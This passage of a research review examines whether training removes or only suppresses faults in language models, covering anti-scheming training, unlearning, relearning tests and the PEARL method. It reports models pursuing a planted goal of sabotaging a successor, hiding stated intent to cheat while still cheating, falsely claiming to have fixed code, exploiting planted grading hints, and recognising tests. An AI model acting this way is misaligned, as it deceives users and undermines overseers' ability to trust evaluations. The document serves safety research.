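Apollo Research and OpenAI also gave the anti-scheming training to a version of o4-mini that they had first trained to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor. The model mostly stopped acting on the goal. Testers who kept looking for weaknesses still found cases in which it broke the rules to pursue the goal, so the training had suppressed it, in the terms used here.

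Penalising the model's stated reasoning would not solve this, because a model penalised this way can stop stating its intention to cheat and still cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes this pattern in its review of earlier work.

### Evidence from everyday use

Prompts from real use avoid some of these problems, since they don't look like tests. OpenAI tested the anti-scheming training on an internal set of conversations representative of ChatGPT use. The deception in these conversations is more ordinary, such as the model claiming to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Training reduced this deception from 31.4% to 14.2%.

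That is a reduction of about 55%, whereas covert actions in the 26 purpose-built evaluations fell by about 97%. The two tests differ in what they measure and how, so the gap doesn't prove that recognising the tests inflated the 97% figure. OpenAI considers test recognition one possible reason for the gap and says that it doesn't fully understand the difference. A developer who had looked only at the purpose-built evaluations would still have expected a much larger reduction than the other test found.

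A better test would follow a specific behaviour that developers had trained against and measure how often it returned after release. The closest example here is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, which tracks how often the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in real conversations, a habit that training had accidentally rewarded. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI withdrew a "Nerdy" personality setting in March 2026, and rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that setting.

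This case does not show that a penalised behaviour came back. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Removing a reward also differs from giving a penalty, because it stops encouraging the habit without discouraging it. The case does show that weekly counts from real conversations can reveal a habit that no one thought to test for.

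### How far broad training can help

Anthropic's RLHF and the benign chat examples used by Dubiński and colleagues have the same weakness. The models learned their faults largely from code, but the correction took place in chat. The prompts most worth testing therefore resemble the data the models learned their faults from, but not the data used to correct them.

The same comparison suggests that if a model cheats in coding environments, a developer would do better to penalise the cheating there, where the model will produce plenty of examples. The results from chat-only correction are evidence against correcting a fault in the wrong environments, but only weak evidence against penalties in general.

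Training that covers few situations may also carry over well to others. The anti-scheming training was narrow, yet covert actions became rare in evaluations that other researchers had designed separately, perhaps because the models learned to apply a general rule. The result may be partly due to the models recognising the tests, but it is still the best evidence here of a change that goes beyond the training prompts. Qi and colleagues made refusals much harder to bypass by widening the training to include responses that had already begun badly.

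Even the results for the insecure-code model offer some support for removal. In the original experiments on insecure code, 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned on the standard questions and 65% when the prompts contained coding cues. After training on 10,000 benign examples, the rate with a coding prompt was 0.41%. The figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough, but very little of the visible behaviour was left. Tests with changed prompts can't show whether training on a few more examples of insecure code would quickly bring it back.

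A fault can also be absent under several test prompts and appear under another, so how the prompts differ matters more than how many there are. GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under two variations of its inoculation prompt, but 11.6% of its answers under the original wording were misaligned.

A test of the cheating model should also compare it with the ordinary version, which followed 26% of planted hints, rather than with a target of zero. Showing that a penalised model matches this rate in every new format takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 30%, a tester would need about 2,000 questions for each model, or somewhat fewer if both models answered the same ones. With 200 questions, the number He and colleagues used, the tester could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more.

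## Tests by further training

Further training can bring back a fault that no test prompt reveals, but any model would learn the fault from enough examples. The test therefore needs a fresh-model control, a model that never had the fault and gets the same further training. If the fault returns faster than the control learns it, it was not fully removed.

### Pictures that a network seemed to forget

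Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, applied this control to small image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled pictures, and then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. For the control, they trained another network from scratch without those 500 pictures. They chose atypical aeroplanes because a network recognises a typical one whether or not it was trained on that picture.

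The control classified slightly under half of the untypical pictures correctly. Several unlearning methods brought the original network down to about the same level, so it seemed to have forgotten them. The researchers then trained all the networks further on only the remaining pictures. The control's accuracy on the untypical pictures stayed the same, while that of many unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%. One of the methods that failed this way combines gradient ascent on the unwanted pictures with ordinary training on the rest.

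The further training contained none of the forgotten pictures, so the networks can't have relearned their labels from it. The old weights must still have held most of what was needed to classify those pictures.

### Identical outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found something similar in language models. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's token probabilities in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. The bilingual model appeared from its outputs to have lost its Korean, but when they trained both models on Korean text, it relearned the language much faster than the control learned it. The same happened with a model that had learned multiplication and division.

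This training used imitation, with no penalty. Imitation constrained the model more tightly than a penalty would, because it set a target probability for every token. If a model can match the control's outputs perfectly and still recover an ability easily, there is little reason to expect a penalty to remove the ability just because the outputs look right.

A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same control learned Korean about as slowly as the control itself. Lee, Foote and colleagues used this result to make unlearning harder to reverse. They first applied a standard unlearning method to a model, then trained a new network to imitate the result. One such method, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on unwanted text with ordinary training on other text. Models that had undergone only gradient difference relearned the ability quickly, while the networks trained to imitate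 them relearned it much more slowly.

A version that needs less compute, called UNDO, shrinks the unlearned model's weights, adds random noise and trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, and training it took 60% to 80% as much compute. This might also work on a penalised model, but the resulting model would copy any fault that the penalised model still showed on the texts used for imitation.

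### Gradient ascent on stored facts

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran the control on methods that use a negative gradient in *Distance Is Not Enough*. Their Llama models learned facts about invented authors and then unlearned some of them. The control model had never trained on the facts the others unlearned. The table shows extraction strength for the 1-billion-parameter model. The score is higher when a model can reproduce more of the unlearned answers.

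| Method | After unlearning | After training on other facts | After training on unlearned facts | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

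After gradient ascent, training on other facts more than tripled the score, while the control's score did not rise. Even training on the unlearned facts barely raised the control's score, so this amount of training was too little to teach those facts from scratch. Nearly all of the other models' gains must have come from knowledge they had kept. RMU, which has no output penalty and instead pushes the model's activations in a random direction, was the least durable of the four methods here.

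Gradient ascent seems more durable than gradient difference in the fourth column because it had damaged the model too badly for it to recite much of anything. The model's general utility score was 0.199, against 0.596 for the control, and further training on the unlearned facts raised it only to 0.359. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) likewise warns that in relearning tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a collapsed model can pass for one that resists relearning.

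Researchers disagree about what makes unlearning last. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the networks whose weights had moved furthest from the original usually resisted relearning best. That would suggest the effects of penalties are easy to undo, because DPO and reinforcement learning often change the weights very little. But Chen and colleagues found that distance was a weak predictor in language models. Its rank correlation with the return of unlearned facts was −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Their own measure, based on whether the update changed weights that matter mainly for the unlearned text, had a correlation of −0.78.

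Which weights unlearning changes affects whether it lasts through further training, because a weight changes in proportion to the activation at its input. Training on other text barely changes weights whose inputs are active only on the unlearned text, so the changes unlearning made to those weights last. They are less likely to last if the further training includes some of the unlearned text, because that text activates the same inputs again.

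Further training doesn't always restore unlearned facts. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), training a model on part of the unlearned material recovered little of the rest.

### Why a disposition is harder to test

If training on some unlearned facts brings back others, the model must have kept those others, because a model that has never read about an invented author can't guess where the author was born. Dispositions, however, naturally spread from one case to the next. An ordinary model that learns to follow hints in grading code will probably start to follow some hints in system notes too. So when a disposition returns in cases that the further training left out, that is only weak evidence that the model had kept it.

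An ordinary model may also have the disposition already. GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 26.1% before it learned to cheat. If correction lowers a cheating model's rate to 5% and later training raises it to 20%, the model may just be moving back towards ordinary behaviour.

Correcting a disposition usually also trains an opposing one, such as ignoring hints. Because the fresh model lacks this opposing training, the corrected model can relearn more slowly than it does, even if part of the fault survives. *UNO* (2025) found slower relearning in image generators trained on handwritten digits. After the same relearning, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten digit than a model retrained without that digit.

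A good test of a disposition needs two ordinary models as controls, one that goes straight to the further training and one that first receives the same correction as the faulty model. If the corrected faulty model relearns the fault faster than the corrected ordinary model learns it, the extra speed must come from something the original fault left behind.

### The cheating model after correction

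He et al. corrected their hint-following GPT-OSS-20B with several methods and then tried to bring the cheating back. The model had an exploit rate of 70.3% before correction. The table gives the rate afterwards, in per cent, averaged over three runs. PEARL, their own method, is a variant of GRPO that starts some responses from a bad opening.

| Training signal | After correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
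|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

Gradient ascent reduced the rate only to 44.7%. SFT and GRPO gave almost the same results at every stage, although only GRPO uses penalties. For this fault, the correction was about as durable with explicit penalties as with good examples alone.

The relearning was fast. The 2,000 examples amounted to about 16 updates, compared with about 190 smaller ones in the original training in cheating. But the speed is hard to interpret because the experiment did not include a fresh model as a control. An ordinary model starts at 26.1%, and the same 16 updates might well have taken it past 36%. PEARL's final rate of 21.8% is still below the ordinary model's starting rate.

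The methods also started from different rates after correction, which makes the rises hard to compare. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by saving many versions of each model during unlearning and comparing those whose scores were nearly equal before relearning. PEARL's advantage over SFT is much larger at 2,000 examples than at the start, so the starting rates probably don't explain all of it.

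The unrelated examples were solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Training on them roughly doubled all three exploit rates, although none contained a planted hint. For SFT, the model copied the hint on about 12 test questions instead of 7. This could be the trained habit coming back or the ordinary tendency to trust hints. Telling the two apart would require a comparison with an ordinary model given the same correction.

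He and colleagues also checked whether the corrected models still reasoned toward the planted answer and changed only the final letter. In the cheating model, 33% of correct answers followed reasoning that pointed to the planted option. After correction, the figure was at most 7% for every method. The check used only 30 questions, but it gives some evidence that correction changed the reasoning as well as the final letter.

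### How PEARL trains on bad openings

An ordinary on-policy penalty stops working once the bad responses stop appearing. Qi and colleagues found that it also tends to affect mainly the first tokens of a response. PEARL addresses both problems by starting the model partway through a bad response and training how it continues.

Before the reinforcement learning begins, the researchers draw 50 responses to each question from the cheating model and keep those that give the planted answer. During training, the model writes four continuations for each question from a normal start and four from each of two bad openings. Each bad opening is the beginning of a kept response, cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens. A continuation earns +1 for the true answer and −1 for the planted one, and PEARL discards continuations that give any other wrong answer.

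Suppose the stored opening ends just after the model has written that the hint points to E. Three continuations give E, and the fourth goes back to the problem and gives D. The normalised advantages are −0.58 for each continuation that gives E and 1.73 for the one that gives D, so training makes the latter more likely. The update excludes the opening, so the model gets no penalty for words that the researchers supplied.

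PEARL normalises rewards separately for each starting point. If all four responses from the normal start are correct, they produce no update, but the continuations from a bad opening may still earn different rewards and so produce one. If PEARL pooled all the responses, the easy successes would affect the advantages of the hard cases.

Bad openings alone don't explain PEARL's results; combining them with on-policy training seems to matter. He et al. also tried SFT on examples with a bad opening, a fixed sentence of correction and then an honest answer. After training on 2,000 cheating examples, that model reached 35.4%, the same as with ordinary SFT.

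Some of PEARL's advantage over GRPO has other causes. PEARL generated up to three times as many responses per question, and GRPO gave a reward of −0.2 to the other wrong answers, which PEARL discarded. Group size also matters, since GRPO ended at somewhat over 20% after 2,000 cheating examples with eight responses per group, compared with 36.3% with four.

PEARL was not always the most durable method, as SFT held up better on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, after further training on 2,000 cheating examples. SFT had the advantage of training data that directly targeted the fault.

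### A fault with no single trigger

The results were quite different for a broader fault. He et al. trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. No single cue triggered the fault, so they used 500 general safety prompts to correct it. For GRPO and PEARL, another model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and scores below 50 became negative rewards.

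They then trained the corrected models on the insecure code again. The first row is the control, an ordinary GPT-OSS-20B given the same training. All figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.45 | 13.31 | 19.11 | 26.52 |
| SFT | 3.83 | 7.21 | 10.48 | 14.82 |
| Gradient ascent on the insecure code | 4.28 | 9.41 | 10.68 | 14.09 |
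| GRPO after brief SFT | 3.15 | 4.30 | 5.52 | 6.28 |
| GRPO alone | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.22 |
| PEARL after brief SFT | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.67 |

He et al. call the SFT correction fragile because misalignment rose to 14.82% after further training. But the control, an ordinary model, reached 26.52% with the same data, so the rise doesn't show that the original misalignment survived SFT. Every corrected model in the table became misaligned more slowly than the control.

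This doesn't prove that the fault was removed, because the ordinary model had not received the 500 safety prompts. The corrected models might have kept part of the fault and gained enough resistance from the safety training to hide it. To find out, the researchers would need to give an ordinary model the same safety training and then train it on the insecure code.

The comparison still favours reinforcement learning over SFT. GRPO alone was more durable than GRPO after SFT, which suggests that the SFT stage did not cause the resistance. With 24 responses generated per question, as in PEARL, GRPO alone ended with 1.50% of answers misaligned, or about 12 out of 800. PEARL without the SFT stage ended with 0.12%, or about one. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the penalties, because both methods also reward good answers.

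The exact rates depend on which model judges the answers. With three other judges, the rates after 18,000 examples were 6.5% to 13.3% for GRPO after SFT and 13.3% to 17.1% for SFT. PEARL's rate was 0.5% or less with all three. PEARL also did well on 48 additional questions that were not used in training.

Differences in the training text can make a correction look durable when it isn't. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples corrected the model, and the second round of bad advice did not seem to misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

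A similar problem could affect the results for insecure code. The safety answers averaged about 300 words of prose, while the retraining data was code, so a model could learn to behave well in prose and badly around code. The test questions were ordinary and didn't include the coding prompts that brought misalignment back in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. This can't easily explain why PEARL did better than SFT, since both used the same safety prompts, but it could mean all the rates are too low.

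### When GRPO has nothing to learn from

GRPO alone failed on the cheating version of Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate rose from 71.9% to 74.8%, and accuracy on questions without a hint fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. With one pass of SFT before GRPO, the exploit rate fell to 1.3%, but accuracy without a hint was still only 40.8%.

He and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of contrast within the groups. The cheating model answered only 9.7% of the hinted questions correctly, so at least about two thirds of the groups of four probably contained no correct answer. SFT gave GRPO some good answers to reward. But groups with no contrast produce no update, so they can't explain why accuracy fell by almost half. Some of the damage may have come from groups that contained only copies and other wrong answers, where the reward of −0.2 for copies gave the other wrong answers a positive advantage.

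Ordinary SFT on the 6,000 unrelated mathematics and code examples then cut the failed model's exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% and raised its accuracy without hints to 50.8%. None of the examples mentioned a hint, yet this training succeeded where the penalties had failed. Further training on unrelated data is therefore not a neutral test, because it can remove a fault as well as reveal one.

An unreviewed 2026 report on work still in progress, by an overlapping group of researchers, found this kind of failure much more often. The researchers trained three models to follow hints in grading code or metadata, or the opinion of an invented authority. After correction with SFT, the exploit rate fell by 83 percentage points on average. With GRPO and PPO, it fell by only 13 points on average, with individual results ranging from 0 to 98. With DPO, it fell by about 1 point on average in eight of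 nine conditions.

The project's training logs show zero-variance collapse directly. In every failed GRPO or PPO run, every response had zero advantage at every step. The outcome could depend on the random seed. For the grading-code fault in Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO lowered the exploit rate by 82 and 77 points with two seeds and left it unchanged with a third.

It is less clear why some seeds escaped the collapse. The researchers tested two Llama models, one that GRPO later corrected and one on which it failed, by sampling eight answers from each to each of 30 questions at the usual temperature. Both models gave only the planted answer. At a higher temperature, which makes sampling more random, both gave a few different answers, so this quick check would not have predicted which run would work.

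DPO doesn't need the model to produce good answers, so the project attributes its failure to margin saturation instead. DPO can widen the margin between two stored responses until its coefficient is small, even though the model still gives the planted answer when it generates its own response. DPO succeeded only on the metadata fault in GPT-OSS-20B, where the exploit rate fell from 99.0% to 31.0%. The rate rose to 90.5% after a further round of DPO on other questions.

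An ordinary GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 88.5% on the same test, so this result is weaker evidence of suppression than it looks. The second round of DPO may have undone the correction without reviving anything specific to the trained fault. The project also reports a DPO loss of −7.70 for this model, although the standard DPO loss can't be negative, so its DPO results at this size may not apply to the standard method.

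Other work suggests that DPO does not always fail. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) retrained models that had learned to give unsafe answers. DPO restored safety better than the other methods in most cases, but it made the models somewhat less useful.

### Why the two sets of results differ

The models in the project cheated more consistently than the GPT-OSS-20B model in the experiments by He and colleagues, with exploit rates of 98.5% to 100% compared with 70.3%. If the rate were the same on every question, a group of four responses would contain both copies and other answers about 75% of the time at 70.3%, but only 6% of the time at 98.5%. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so at 98.5% it would have very little to learn from.

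The correction data also favoured SFT in the project. The researchers knew which hints they had planted and corrected the models on the same kind of question with the right answers, so SFT could directly overwrite the response to each hint. He and colleagues gave SFT the same advantage on the cheating model, and SFT matched GRPO there. They had no such targeted data for the insecure-code model, and reinforcement learning did better than SFT on it.

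A planted hint leads to one wrong letter, which a model can learn to give every time, while misalignment from insecure code takes many forms and appears in fewer than a third of answers. Most groups of eight answers therefore contain some good ones to compare with the bad. A penalty works best on this second kind of fault, if the model shows it often enough in training.

The project's claim that SFT erased the faults is based on the corrected models copying hints 26% to 34% of the time, compared with 33% to 44% for models that never had the fault. But the project's later training used only ordinary data, with no examples of the fault, so it didn't test whether the corrected models would relearn the fault faster than the fault-free ones. He et al. did retrain on the fault, but they had no fault-free model for comparison in the hint-following case. Neither study therefore shows whether SFT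 or GRPO removed the hint-following habit.
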